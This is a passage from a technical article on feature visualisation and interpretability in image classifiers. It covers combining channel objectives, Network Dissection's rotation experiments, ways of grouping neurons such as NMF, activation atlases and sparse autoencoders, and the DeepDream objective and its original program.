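This pair probably works so well because one channel constrains colour and the other constrains arrangement, so the same pixels can satisfy both. If two channels need different shapes in the same place, the search has to divide the picture between them, draw a hybrid, or neglect one of them, and the sum doesn't specify which.

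A few attractive pairs also say little about how often addition produces something meaningful. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested every pair of the 256 channels in an early layer of a ResNet-50, a total of 32,640 pairs. The network had learned to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They put the channels' activations on a common scale, added them in pairs, and found the five photographs with the highest total for each pair. An interpretability index, II, measured how alike those photographs looked. The gain from adding channels a and b was

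synergy(a, b) = II(a + b) − max[II(a), II(b)]

Most pairs had a negative synergy, so adding the channels made the top photographs less alike than those of the better single channel. The channels that scored best alone had the least to gain. A sizeable minority of pairs had a positive synergy, including some whose activations were uncorrelated. These results suggest that the black-and-white mosaic belongs to this minority, although the experiment used photographs, not optimised images. The index is only a rough substitute for human judgement. It predicted people's choices best in early layers, where it scored up to 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

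### Interpolating between two channels

Interpolation replaces the single sum with a series of weighted sums. A second notebook for Lucid optimises five images at once for channels 476 and 460 of mixed4a. The first image has weights of 1 and 0, the second 0.75 and 0.25, and so on to 0 and 1. Ovals begin to appear among the art patterns in the second image.

It is hard to follow such a series when eyes and other landmarks move from one image to the next. Each image starts from its own random noise, and even five runs with the same objective produce five different layouts. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* describes a remedy, which is to build every image partly from shared variables:

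P_i = σ(P_unique,i + P_shared)

Here P_i is image i, and σ is the sigmoid function, which keeps colours within range. The objective stays the same, but more starting points now lead to images with matching layouts.

In the notebook, six images of 128 × 128 pixels share four coarse grids, with 64, 32, 16 and 8 values along each side, which the program enlarges smoothly to full size. Two more grids have one version for each end of the series, and the images in between use a blend of both versions. Each image also has its own full-resolution part. With this arrangement, a yellow swirl in the top left corner gradually turned into an eye.

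Sharing everything would make the six images identical. The notebook includes this case, and its score indicates how compatible the two channels are. Each channel's weights across the six images add up to 3, so the shared image maximises three times the sum of the two activations. Its score of 6,464 therefore implies a sum of about 2,155. Separate images reached 1,281 and 1,673, or 2,954 in total, so the single image produced about 73% of the activation that two images did.

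An optional alignment term makes the images even more similar. It penalises differences between their activations in mixed3b and mixed4a, most heavily for images next to each other in the series. The notebook gives the term a weight of 0.1. Each image then depends on its neighbours as well as on its own two channels, so Lucid describes the result as mostly an aesthetic experiment. According to Lucent's documentation, the term may be obsolete because shared variables work well enough alone.

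An aligned series looks smooth partly because the shared grids encourage a common layout for any two channels. A swirl that becomes an eye in the same corner shows that one layout can work for both channels, but it is not evidence that the network treats swirls and eyes as related.

A weighted sum can also skip mixed images as the weight changes. In the ring with two channels, the all-white image is best while the weight on the bright-spot channel is below 5/9, and the alternating image is best above that. Mixed arrangements, such as one with channel means of 1.5 and 1, are not best at any weight. A sudden change in a series of images may therefore come from the objective rather than from a gap in what the network can represent. Maximising the minimum of the two channel means would be a better way to get a balanced image.

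### Random directions and single channels

Any list of weights can serve as a target, which raises the question of whether single channels are more meaningful than other directions. *Feature Visualization* cites 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues that found random directions just as meaningful. They looked at the real images that activated each direction most strongly, and the images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a single channel.

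Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement by eye with a count. They assembled Broden, a dataset with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, objects and parts of objects. Most of the labels mark individual pixels. The test of a channel has four steps:

1. Find the threshold that the channel's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the dataset.
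2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labels and mark the region above the threshold.
3. Divide the area that this region shares with a concept's labelled region by the total area that the two cover.
4. Count the channel as a detector of the best-matching concept if the result is above 0.04.

The score for the whole layer is the number of different concepts with at least one detector.

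They applied this to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an older classifier, after training it to recognise 205 kinds of places. They multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix Q, which replaces each of its 256 channels with a random mixture of all of them. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations produced smaller losses, which grew with the angle.

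A rotation loses no information, because a network that first undoes it gives the same output from Qa as the original network gives from a. To check that a network can also learn from rotated activations, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, retrained the upper layers of a places classifier. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it, so the loss of detectors doesn't come from the activations becoming less useful for classification. They also repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other versions of AlexNet, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

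This is good evidence against the view that all directions are equally interpretable. It also explains how the earlier comparison could mislead, since a few extreme images can look coherent even when the direction is a poor detector overall. For one rotated direction in Zhou and colleagues, the top images all looked like heads, but the direction matched heads less well across the whole dataset. Some random mixtures may also get their top images mainly from one channel with a large weight and a very high activation.

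*Feature Visualization* reports something in between, that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than single channels. This fits the rotation experiment, in which a fifth of the count remained. The article's pictures can't show how often random directions are interpretable, because the directions were picked by hand for interpretability. The Lucid notebook draws 528 random weights for mixed4d, so readers can visualise random directions without this selection.

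It is less certain why training should favour the axes. One common explanation is that the ReLU acts on each channel separately, which gives the axes a role in the calculation that other directions lack. Klindt and colleagues offer a formal version of this argument. Training conditions also matter. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer detectors in a network trained with batch normalisation, a technique that rescales each channel's activations during training. They suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes as it learns.

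### Concepts that need several channels

The rotation experiment compares single channels with random mixtures only. A carefully chosen mixture might do better than either, and Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, tested this with the Broden concepts. For each concept they found the best single channel in a layer of AlexNet and also learned a weighted combination of all the channels. One task was to mark the pixels that belong to the concept, and the other was to decide whether the concept appears in the image at all. In the second task, the detector was

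f(x) = σ(b + Σ over z of w_z · ā_z)

where ā_z is the average activation of channel z and b is a constant. Apart from the constant and the sigmoid, this is the direction objective, so the learned weights could be used directly to make an image.

On images held back from training, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for most concepts. Depending on the layer, this was true of 75.7% to 91.6% of concepts in the pixel task and 85.0% to 90.2% in the other task. Many of the exceptions had too few training examples. In the last convolutional layer, for instance, 103 of the 133 exceptions in the other task had 20 or fewer.

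The number of channels needed varied with the kind of concept. In the pixel task, performance in the last convolutional layer peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the other task, scenes needed about 15 channels and most other kinds about 50. Channels also helped detect several concepts. One was the best detector for sheep, horses and cows, apparently because it responds to the torso of a grazing animal.

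These results are consistent with the rotation experiment, because single channels can be better than random mixtures and still be worse than mixtures fitted to a concept. Fong and Vedaldi also found that, from the third layer onwards, for about 80% of the concepts, channels that detected the concept well on their own tended to have larger weights in the combination. A single channel therefore often gives a fair but incomplete picture of the concept.

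Net2Vec also does arithmetic with the learned weights. The concept nearest to "grass" plus "blue" minus "green" was "sky", and "tree" minus "wood" led to plants and flowers. The cosine similarity to "sky" was weak, at 0.17. For random lists of 256 weights, the largest of nearly 700 cosine similarities would usually be about 0.2. The result is still interesting because "sky" ranked first.

A direction that detects a concept may not represent the concept itself, because a combination of channels can succeed by using whatever tends to appear near it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed this by training a second set of probes on images that lacked the target concept but in which the first probes had wrongly detected it. These new probes still detected the actual concept with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The ordinary and new directions for each concept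 had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so they had much in common.

Joint visualisation is a useful check here because it reveals differences between directions that accuracy alone would not. The optimised image for an ordinary "car" direction contained vegetation and road. Removing the part of this direction that it shared with the deliberately wrong one made both much less prominent. Directions learned from pixel labels, as in one of the Net2Vec tasks, also produced images of cars with less road and boats with less water.

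### Later evidence on privileged channels

Later work has mostly changed the directions that single channels are compared with. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) still found many interpretable channels in newer networks, trained with and without labels. But Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023), in *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, learned a rotation instead of drawing one at random. They used no concept labels, and chose the new axes so that only a few would be strongly active at any position. The rotated axes scored higher than the original channels on measures adapted from Network Dissection. The 80% loss therefore applies to random rotations, not all rotations, and the original axes are not the best available.

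By clustering activations, Klindt and colleagues likewise found directions whose top images were more alike than those of single channels. They found a similar gap in untrained networks with random weights, so at least part of the advantage may come from the images, the architecture or the clustering itself rather than from training.

The ranking also depends on how one measures interpretability. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) compared common measures on directions from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions. The measures did not correlate with one another, or with a score the researchers had checked in a study with human participants. Studies disagree on whether such directions are more interpretable than single channels. Network Dissection counts matches to a fixed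 list of concepts, while Klindt and colleagues measure how alike the top images look, so a direction could do well on one test and badly on the other.

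## Deciding which neurons form a group

A direction objective accepts any list of weights, and a direction in mixed4d has 528 of them. Fong and Vedaldi learned their weights from labelled concepts, but a researcher trying to find out what a network has learned may not know which concepts to label. Other methods find the weights from the network's own activations, some using a single photograph and others a million. A picture of a group is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the group was chosen.

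### Factorising one image

GoogLeNet has several channels that respond to floppy ears, each with a slightly different droop, length and surroundings. A photograph of a Labrador probably activates many of these channels at the same positions. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) uses matrix factorisation to find channels and positions that are active together, and treats them as one unit.

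The first step is to flatten the layer's activations for the photograph into a matrix A, with one row per position and one column per channel. For mixed4d, A has 196 rows and 528 columns. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) then looks for two smaller matrices, with no negative entries, whose product is as close as possible to A:

minimise ‖A − S·G‖², subject to S ≥ 0 and G ≥ 0

Here ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Each row of G defines a group by giving one weight per channel, and the matching column of S gives the amount of that group at every position. The researcher chooses the number of groups. The program typically starts from random entries and improves S and G in turn until the error stops falling. With six groups, S and G contain 4,344 numbers in total, compared with 103,488 in A.

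A layer with four positions and three channels is small enough to factorise by hand:

| Position | Activations | Amount of (2, 1, 0) | Amount of (0, 1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (4, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | (0, 1, 3) | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | (2, 2, 3) | 1 | 1 |

The groups (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) reproduce all four rows exactly. Position 2 has the same pattern as position 1 at twice the strength, and position 4 contains both patterns. The second channel belongs to both groups, which would be impossible if the method assigned each channel to only one group.

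The ban on negative entries makes (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) the only solution, apart from their scale. Without it, the groups (2, 2, 3) and (2, 0, −3) would fit just as well, because half the first plus half the second gives (2, 1, 0), and half the first minus half the second gives (0, 1, 3). Position 3, which contains a single pattern, would then be a partial cancellation of two mixtures. The constraint suits a ReLU layer, whose activations are never negative. In the experience of Olah and colleagues, it makes the groups less efficient as a summary but more independent and meaningful.

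The program then optimises one image per group, using the group's row of G as the weights of a direction objective. This image shows what the group responds to. To show where in the photograph this appears, the program also overlays the group's column of S as a heat map.

The same procedure can factorise other matrices of the same shape. It can use the gradient of an output score, such as the score for "Labrador retriever", with respect to each activation. It can also use attributions, which multiply each activation by its gradient to estimate how much it contributed to the score. Factorising the activations summarises what the layer detected, while the gradients show what would change the score and the attributions show what produced it. A channel has zero attribution if it is strongly active but has no gradient, or if it has a large gradient but is inactive. Gradients and attributions can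 be negative, so NMF needs an adjustment, such as handling the positive and negative parts separately.

One can also factorise the activations first and then calculate each group's attribution. Suppose the gradient in the small example is (1, −1, 0) at every position. One unit of (2, 1, 0) then adds 2 − 1 = 1 to the score, and one unit of (0, 1, 3) subtracts 1. The photograph contains 4 units of the first pattern and 2 of the second, so they contribute 4 and −2. In a demonstration with a photograph of a dog and a cat, the contributions of six groups from mixed4d to "Labrador retriever" ranged from −2.1 to 3.8. The two groups with the highest contributions both had small negative contributions to "tiger cat". These figures are linear estimates and may be wrong where later layers respond nonlinearly.

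The groups do not carry over to another photograph, because they depend on which channels were active together in this one. If a new photograph has a position with activations (0, 3, 1), the best non-negative mixture of (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 3) leaves 52% of its squared length unexplained. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* therefore computes new groups for every image. Groups from two layers of the same image may not match either. To address this, before factorising, the article divides each activation in the earlier layer among the later layer's groups, in proportion to the size of its attribution to each.

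### Groups that hold across images

To find groups that recur, a method has to look at many images at once. An activation atlas, which Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, is a map of the combinations of activations that a layer commonly produces. There are five steps:

1. Run a million ImageNet photographs through the network and keep the activations at one random position in each, avoiding the edges.
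2. Place these million vectors on a flat map with UMAP, a technique that tries to keep similar vectors close together.
3. Lay a grid over the map and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Optimise an image for each average, using the dot product multiplied by a power of the cosine.
5. Label each cell with the output class that it supports most, according to the average attribution.

A group in an atlas is therefore an average activation vector. In the atlas for mixed4c, the images change from animal heads to fur, then to legs and feet, bare ground, beaches and open water. An atlas can also show only the cells that support a particular class. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, these cells show windows, cranes and water. The window cells support "streetcar" even more strongly, so the network uses similar activations for both classes and has to distinguish them by other features, such as water.

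The averages can be misleading. For example, if a cell contains the vectors (10, 0) and (0, 10), its picture represents (5, 5), a combination that may not occur in any photograph. UMAP makes this less likely but does not guarantee that neighbours on the map are close in the original space. Clustering the original vectors with k-means would guarantee this, but Carter and colleagues tried it and found the pictures less interpretable. An atlas also doesn't show how the combinations are built from channels, so it helps little in predicting the effect of a new combination.

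*NeuroCartography* (Park, Das and colleagues, 2021) groups the channels themselves. Two channels belong together if they are strongly active in the same places of the same images. The overlap ratio from Network Dissection can measure this. If one channel is active at places 1, 2 and 3 and the other at 2, 3 and 4, the overlap is 2/4. Comparing every pair of channels this way would be slow, so the program uses min-hashing, which gives each channel a short code that channels with a large overlap are likely to share. A workstation with eight graphics processors analysed GoogLeNet for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in less than a day. A large study with human participants found that the groups represented coherent concepts.

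These groups are sets of channels within one layer, so *ConceptExplainer* (2022) describes the concepts as layer-dependent. Park and colleagues illustrate each group with patches of photographs, but maximising the sum of the members' channel objectives would give an optimised image. Their method cannot divide a polysemantic channel, so GoogLeNet's channel for cats and cars has to join one group as a whole. *NeurFlow* (2025) first separates the visual features that each neuron responds to and then matches those features across neurons, so a neuron with two unrelated features can belong to two groups.

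In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) return to NMF but apply it to a whole class. They collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including those it misclassifies, because the aim is to explain the network rather than the labels. They cut crops from these images, run each crop through the network, and average its activations over all positions, so each row of the matrix stands for a crop instead of a position. Averaging also means that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom count as the same concept.

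CRAFT can reuse the resulting concepts on a new image by keeping their weights fixed and finding only the non-negative amounts that best reproduce the image's activations. For "chain saw", the concepts in a ResNet-50 appeared to be the engine, the blade, people's heads, vegetation, jeans and tree trunks. If a concept is hard to recognise, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts.

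In one example, ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear in photographs of snow shovelling. An ordinary heat map showed where the important pixels were, but not that the network had treated a spacesuit as winter clothing. Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's explanations help people predict the network's output for new images. They helped significantly more than heat maps in two of three scenarios.

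### More features than channels

NMF describes a layer with fewer groups than it has channels, but a full description may need more groups than channels. Superposition, the likely explanation for GoogLeNet's scattered car feature, lets a layer represent extra features by giving each one its own direction instead of its own channel. A space with 528 dimensions can hold only 528 directions at right angles to one another, so any further features must overlap with others.

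Suppose a layer with two channels represents three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) could then come from 3 units of the first feature and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Both descriptions fit exactly, but the one with a single feature is more plausible if features are rarely present together.

A sparse autoencoder applies this reasoning to a whole layer. It rewrites an activation vector x as

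x ≈ b + Σ f_i(x) · d_i

where d_i is the direction of feature i, f_i(x) is its amount, and b is a constant vector. Its encoder calculates the amounts, and its decoder adds up the directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |f_i(x)|

where x̂ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. In the example, the amounts add up to 7 in one description and 5 in the other, so the penalty favours the single feature. The autoencoder can have many more features than the layer has channels.

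Each d_i can serve as the target of a direction objective, but overlapping directions can bring other features into the image. For example, each unit of the third feature also raises the dot product with (0, 1) by 0.8. Another option is to maximise f_i(x) itself by backpropagating through the encoder and the network. This may isolate the feature better, because the encoder can give negative weights to channels that indicate a competing feature.

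Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of GoogLeNet. For mixed3b, the autoencoder covered the 96 channels of the 5 × 5 branch, which contains most of the curve detectors, and learned eight features per channel. Each known curve channel responds to a limited range of orientations, and there are gaps between these ranges. Gorton tested the features on synthetic curves with many orientations and radii. Some features matched the known channels, and others responded to curves in the gaps. Visualising every channel separately would have revealed no detector for those orientations, although the network represented them.

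The autoencoder also separated some mixed channels. Channel 376 of mixed3b, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur. Channel 359, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell, and those of the single-curve features rose. These are chosen examples, so they don't establish how many of the features are interpretable.

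Gorton had expected each feature to lie within one branch, but many features in a later autoencoder for the whole of mixed3b seemed to span several branches. Even the most concentrated feature was only about 80% within the 5 × 5 branch. An autoencoder for a single branch will therefore miss part of some features.

In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) trained k-sparse autoencoders on whole layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Instead of using a sparsity penalty, a k-sparse autoencoder keeps the k largest feature activations and sets the others to zero. With k = 32 and 16 features per channel, mixed4d gets 8,448 features, of which at most 32 can be active at one position. In the 5 × 5 branches of mixed4b and mixed4c, Bozoukov found features for animals facing a particular way or standing on one side of the picture. The 5 × 5 branches of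 mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular species, while colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1 × 1 branch.

The strength of this specialisation is hard to judge. The features for animal parts in mixed4d had shares of about 0.4 to 0.6 in the 5 × 5 branch, which contains only 64 of the layer's 528 channels. But if the share is a ratio of vector lengths, as Bozoukov's wording suggests, a feature with equal weights on every channel would have a share of 0.35. A better direction also does not necessarily produce a clearer image. Bozoukov found the optimised images for these layers very abstract and needed photographs to interpret them, although the images and photographs usually agreed.

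### Groups chosen for one decision

A list of 8,448 features is far too long to explain why a network classified one photograph as a cat. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, select only the neurons that contributed most to the decision. Their method, TEXTER, uses integrated gradients to calculate the contributions. For a feature vector z, the contribution of neuron j to the score F_c of class c is

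s_j = z_j × (average of ∂F_c/∂z_j along the straight line from 0 to z)

The average accounts for how the gradient changes as the layer goes from inactive to its actual activations. If the rest of the network is a single linear layer, the gradient is constant and s_j is the activation multiplied by its weight for class c.

TEXTER takes the six neurons with the highest scores and optimises an image for the sum of their activations. For a ResNet's final feature vector, this is a sum of six channel objectives. All six get the same weight, even if one contributed far more to the decision than the others.

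The program then describes the picture in words by using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to compare it with about 130 candidate phrases and keep the closest ones. For one photograph of a cat, this gave "whisker spots". Comparing the photograph itself with the phrases gave "cushions", which were prominent in the photograph but presumably not the reason for the classification.

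To check the groups, Yamauchi and colleagues made such images for 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ran them through the classifiers. ResNet-50 assigned 92% of the images to the class it had predicted for the original photograph. For a vision transformer, the figure was only 11%, but it rose to 99% when the six units were features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the transformer's own neurons. Using autoencoder features with ResNet-50 lowered its figure to 83%, so the choice of units mattered much more for the transformer. The high figures are less surprising, because the units were selected for raising the score of the class. They show that strongly activating the group is enough to produce the class, but not that the original decision depended on the group.

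### Stability and coverage

The methods produce different kinds of group from different amounts of data:

| Method | What a group is | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|
| NMF on one image | Weights on channels, with an amount at each position | One photograph |
| Activation atlas | An average of activation vectors | One position from each of a million photographs |
| NeuroCartography | A set of channels in one layer | Activations across ImageNet |
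| CRAFT | Weights on channels | Crops from one predicted class |
| Sparse autoencoder | A direction, often one of thousands | Many positions or images from the training set |
| TEXTER | The six units that contributed most | One prediction |

Most of these groups are not the only possible ones. The small matrix had just one non-negative solution because two of its channels each belonged to a single group. If every channel had a positive weight in both groups, one could subtract a little of each group from the other and still reproduce the matrix exactly. Different random starts can then produce different groups. The layout of an atlas can be very sensitive to the settings of UMAP, and the size of the grid is somewhat arbitrary. Averaging over a large cell can hide a feature.

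Sparse autoencoders also vary between training runs. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained ten of them on the same activations from a ResNet-18, changing only the random seed, the initial weights and the order of the data. Each learned a different set of features, but suppressing the main feature for a class had nearly the same effect on accuracy in all ten. A feature pictured from one autoencoder may therefore have no exact counterpart in another, even when both support the same conclusion about the class.

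TEXTER's selection has no random step once the starting point for the integrated gradients is fixed, but the cut-off at six is arbitrary. If ten similar channels contribute almost equally, a small change to the photograph could change which six TEXTER selects.

Coverage depends mainly on which activations the researcher collects. An atlas can contain only combinations that occur in its sample, though Carter and colleagues found that 100,000 vectors were often enough. Gorton favoured positions with large activations, and Bozoukov used the ten positions in each image with the longest activation vectors. Both choices save computation by skipping backgrounds, but they may miss features that are always weak. NMF has a similar bias because squared error gives the most weight to large activations. CRAFT covers one class at a time, so it has to find a concept that several classes share, such as vegetation,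 separately for each class. TEXTER uses only six units, which makes its pictures easy to relate to a decision but useless as a survey of the layer.

### Whether a group affects the output

A group can be stable, and easy to recognise in a picture, without having much influence on the network's predictions. The attributions in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* only estimate this influence. CRAFT measures it by changing the amounts of all the concepts at random, rebuilding the activations, and running the rest of the network. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

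T_i = E[Var(Y | all other concepts)] / Var(Y)

Y is the class score. The numerator is the variance in Y when only concept i changes, averaged over the fixed values of the other concepts. An index near zero means that the concept hardly matters. A concept that matters only in combination with another still has an index above zero. The weakness is that the rebuilt activations may be unlike any that a real image produces.

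NeuroCartography uses a more drastic test that needs no input image. It sets every activation in a group to 1 and calculates which groups in later layers become active. One group related to Maltese dogs activated later groups for furry faces, bears' faces and black dogs' faces. This shows that the groups are connected, but a photograph would hardly ever activate a whole group evenly at every position.

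For TEXTER, Yamauchi and colleagues used a segmentation model to mark the region of a photograph that matched each phrase. They then inserted that region into a blank image and measured the class score as the region grew. With ResNet-50, the average score was 0.490, compared with 0.482 for phrases chosen at random. The difference was larger with a self-supervised ResNet-50, which averaged 0.549 compared with 0.508 for random phrases. The researchers accept that plausible phrases may not reflect the evidence the classifier used.

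Carter and colleagues tested their atlases with ordinary pictures. In the atlas for mixed5b, one of the cells that supported "great white shark" also supported "baseball", apparently because red stitching resembles teeth and a pink mouth. They therefore pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network classified the result as a great white shark. Enlarging the ball changed the answer to "baseball". They tried ten such patches, each on 1,000 photographs, and changed the prediction to the intended class about 40% of the time. Choosing the best size and corner for each photograph raised this to about half. They also tried patches of random noise, to check whether the patches worked merely by covering up the original object.

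This is good evidence that the atlas revealed real dependencies, because the pictures led to predictions about new images. It does not show that most cells would pass the same test, since the researchers picked comparisons that looked promising and note that many others yield no effective patch.

Flovik's experiments intervene on the network itself. The ResNet-18 had learned to recognise ten ImageNet categories, and the autoencoder described the averages of its 512 final channels. Optimised images helped to identify the features, and the one for golf balls showed dimpled spheres. To suppress a feature, SALVE changes the weight from channel j to class i as follows:

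w'_ij = w_ij · max(0, 1 − α · |c_j|)

where c_j is the feature's weight on channel j and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppressing the main feature for churches reduced the network's accuracy on churches almost to zero and had little effect on the other nine classes.

That result alone is weak support for the autoencoder's choice of groups, because Flovik suppressed the class about as well with an edit based on the activations of a single photograph, without an autoencoder. The result for a tower feature is more informative. Both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps activated it, but suppressing it reduced accuracy mainly for the pumps. Churches apparently have other features, such as stained glass, that the network can use instead. An image optimised for the tower feature could show what activates it, but not that the network relies on it more for pumps than for churches.

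The method was less precise on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. The features overlapped more, including one that responded to babies, boys and girls, and strong edits affected more of the other classes. This may be partly because the edit weakens a channel's connections to every class, which also weakens any other feature that uses the same channel.

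## A whole layer: the DeepDream objective

DeepDream optimises an image for every neuron in a layer, and the current image determines how much each neuron counts. The methods in the last section instead choose a group of neurons before optimising. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described the idea in *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, and released their code two weeks later in a second post, *DeepDream* (2015). They gave the example of a cloud that looks slightly like a bird. The first change to the image makes the cloud look more like a bird, the network then responds to the bird more strongly, and the process repeats until a detailed bird appears.

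### The objective and its gradient

The DeepDream objective is half the sum of the squared activations of a layer:

J = ½ · Σ over x, y, z of a[x, y, z]²

The half makes the derivative simpler and has no effect on which image is best. The derivative of J with respect to one activation is that activation itself, so the chain rule gives

∂J/∂p = Σ over x, y, z of a[x, y, z] · ∂a[x, y, z]/∂p

where p is the image. Each term contains the gradient for optimising one neuron alone, multiplied by the neuron's current activation. A neuron with an activation of 30 has ten times the weight of a neuron with an activation of 3, and a silent neuron has no weight at all. A silent neuron can still become active later, if a change that suits other neurons happens to suit it too.

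The DeepDream objective amounts to a direction objective with a different direction at each position. That direction is the list of activations at the position, recalculated at every step. The objective requires no concept labels or preset number of groups.

Unlike a plain sum of activations, the objective also does not depend on the choice of channel axes. Rotating the channels, as in the Network Dissection experiment, changes the individual activations but not the sum of their squares, so the gradient for the image stays the same. A DeepDream image therefore provides no evidence on whether single channels are more meaningful than other directions.

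If the values are taken before the ReLU, squaring them causes the same problem as multiplying two activations, because gradient ascent would push a neuron with a negative value further below zero. The image would then mix patterns that excite neurons with patterns that suppress them.

Guerzhoy's lecture slides for a machine learning course, *Deep Dream* (2016), describe the method as making "the rich get richer". They tell students to set the gradient at the chosen layer equal to the activations there. This is the exact gradient of J, although the slides call it a hack and say it is not the gradient. It would be wrong only for the plain sum of the activations, which has a derivative of 1 for every neuron. Google's notebook, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, instead describes the objective as the L2 norm of the activations, which is the square root of their summed squares. The gradient of the norm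 differs from the gradient of J only in length, and the program rescales every gradient, so the two versions produce the same image.

### Two features, ten steps

A small example shows the effect of the weighting. Suppose that an image contains two separate patterns with strengths u_1 and u_2, and that one neuron responds to each, with activation a_i = g_i · u_i. The gain g_i is the amount by which the activation rises for each extra unit of the pattern. A gradient step at rate ε adds ε · g_i · a_i to u_i, so the activation changes as follows:

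a_i ← (1 + ε · g_i²) · a_i

With both gains at 1 and a rate of 0.1, every step multiplies both activations by 1.1. Ten steps take activations of 3 and 1 to about 7.8 and 2.6, still in a ratio of 3 to 1. Maximising the plain sum a_1 + a_2 instead adds ε · g_i² to each activation at every step, regardless of its size. Ten steps then give 4 and 2, and a hundred steps give 13 and 11, so the ratio gradually approaches 1 to 1.

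| Gains | Start | Half the sum of squares, after ten steps | Plain sum, after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 1 | 7.8 and 2.6 | 4 and 2 |
| 1 and 1 | 3 and 0 | 7.8 and 0 | 4 and 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 1 | 7.8 and 28.9 | 4 and 5 |

The last row shows how one feature can come to dominate. The second neuron has twice the gain, so its activation grows by 40% per step instead of 10%. It overtakes the other activation at the fifth step, and after twenty steps it is about 837 while the other is about 20. The plain sum also favours the neuron with the higher gain, but much less strongly.

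The same thing happens in a whole layer if the layer is linear. With activations a = Wp, the gradient is WᵀWp, and repeated steps amount to power iteration, a standard method for finding the pattern that a matrix amplifies most. A real layer is only approximately linear, and only for small changes to the image, but the early steps should still depend mostly on the photograph and the later ones increasingly on the network. If so, a short run is better evidence of what the layer detected in the photograph, and a long run of the patterns it is most sensitive to.

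The example also assumes that the patterns do not interfere with each other. *Feature Visualization II*, a web page unrelated to the article *Feature Visualization*, gives a case where they do. Two features respond to the same four pixels, with these gradients:

- First feature: +1, −1, −1, +1
- Second feature: −1, +1, +1, −1

Under a plain sum, the gradients cancel and the image does not change. Under the squared objective, with activations of 3 and 1, the total is three times the first gradient plus the second, or +2, −2, −2, +2. The stronger feature grows and the weaker one shrinks. When features conflict, squaring therefore usually favours the one that is already more active, and only an exact tie leaves the image unchanged.

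Some programs called DeepDream nevertheless use the plain sum. TensorFlow's *DeepDream*, an official tutorial, maximises the average activation of two layers in InceptionV3, a successor to GoogLeNet. Since the activations come after a ReLU, inactive neurons still receive no gradient, but all active ones receive the same gradient, however strongly they respond. *Feature Visualization II* also uses a plain sum, and reports that the average activation of many features did not change even after optimisation at three image sizes. One image cannot contain the preferred pattern of every channel in a layer with hundreds of channels.

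The coherence of the result is still somewhat puzzling. The same page shows recognisable dreams made without any blurring, but when the target was the output class for a junco, a small bird, starting from a photograph and leaving out the blurring added only noise. The photograph therefore cannot be the whole reason that a layer objective needs less regularisation, and the page does not explain the rest.

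### The program of 2015

The notebook applies the squared objective to GoogLeNet. The user supplies an image and chooses a layer, and the program then repeats these steps:

1. Shift the image by a random number of pixels in each direction. Pixels that leave one edge reappear at the opposite edge.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen layer.
3. Copy the layer's activations into the place where backpropagation expects their gradient.
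4. Backpropagate to the image, which gives a gradient g with one number for each colour value of each pixel.
5. Divide g by the average size of its entries, multiply it by the step size, and add the result to the image.
6. Reverse the shift and clip every colour value to the range from 0 to 255.

The objective appears only in the third step, so a user can change it by writing different numbers there and leaving the rest of the program alone.

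| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Layer | inception_4c/output, which Lucid calls mixed4c |
| Largest shift | 32 pixels |
| Step size | 1.5 |
| Steps at each image size | 10 |
| Number of image sizes | 4 |
| Ratio between sizes | 1.4 |

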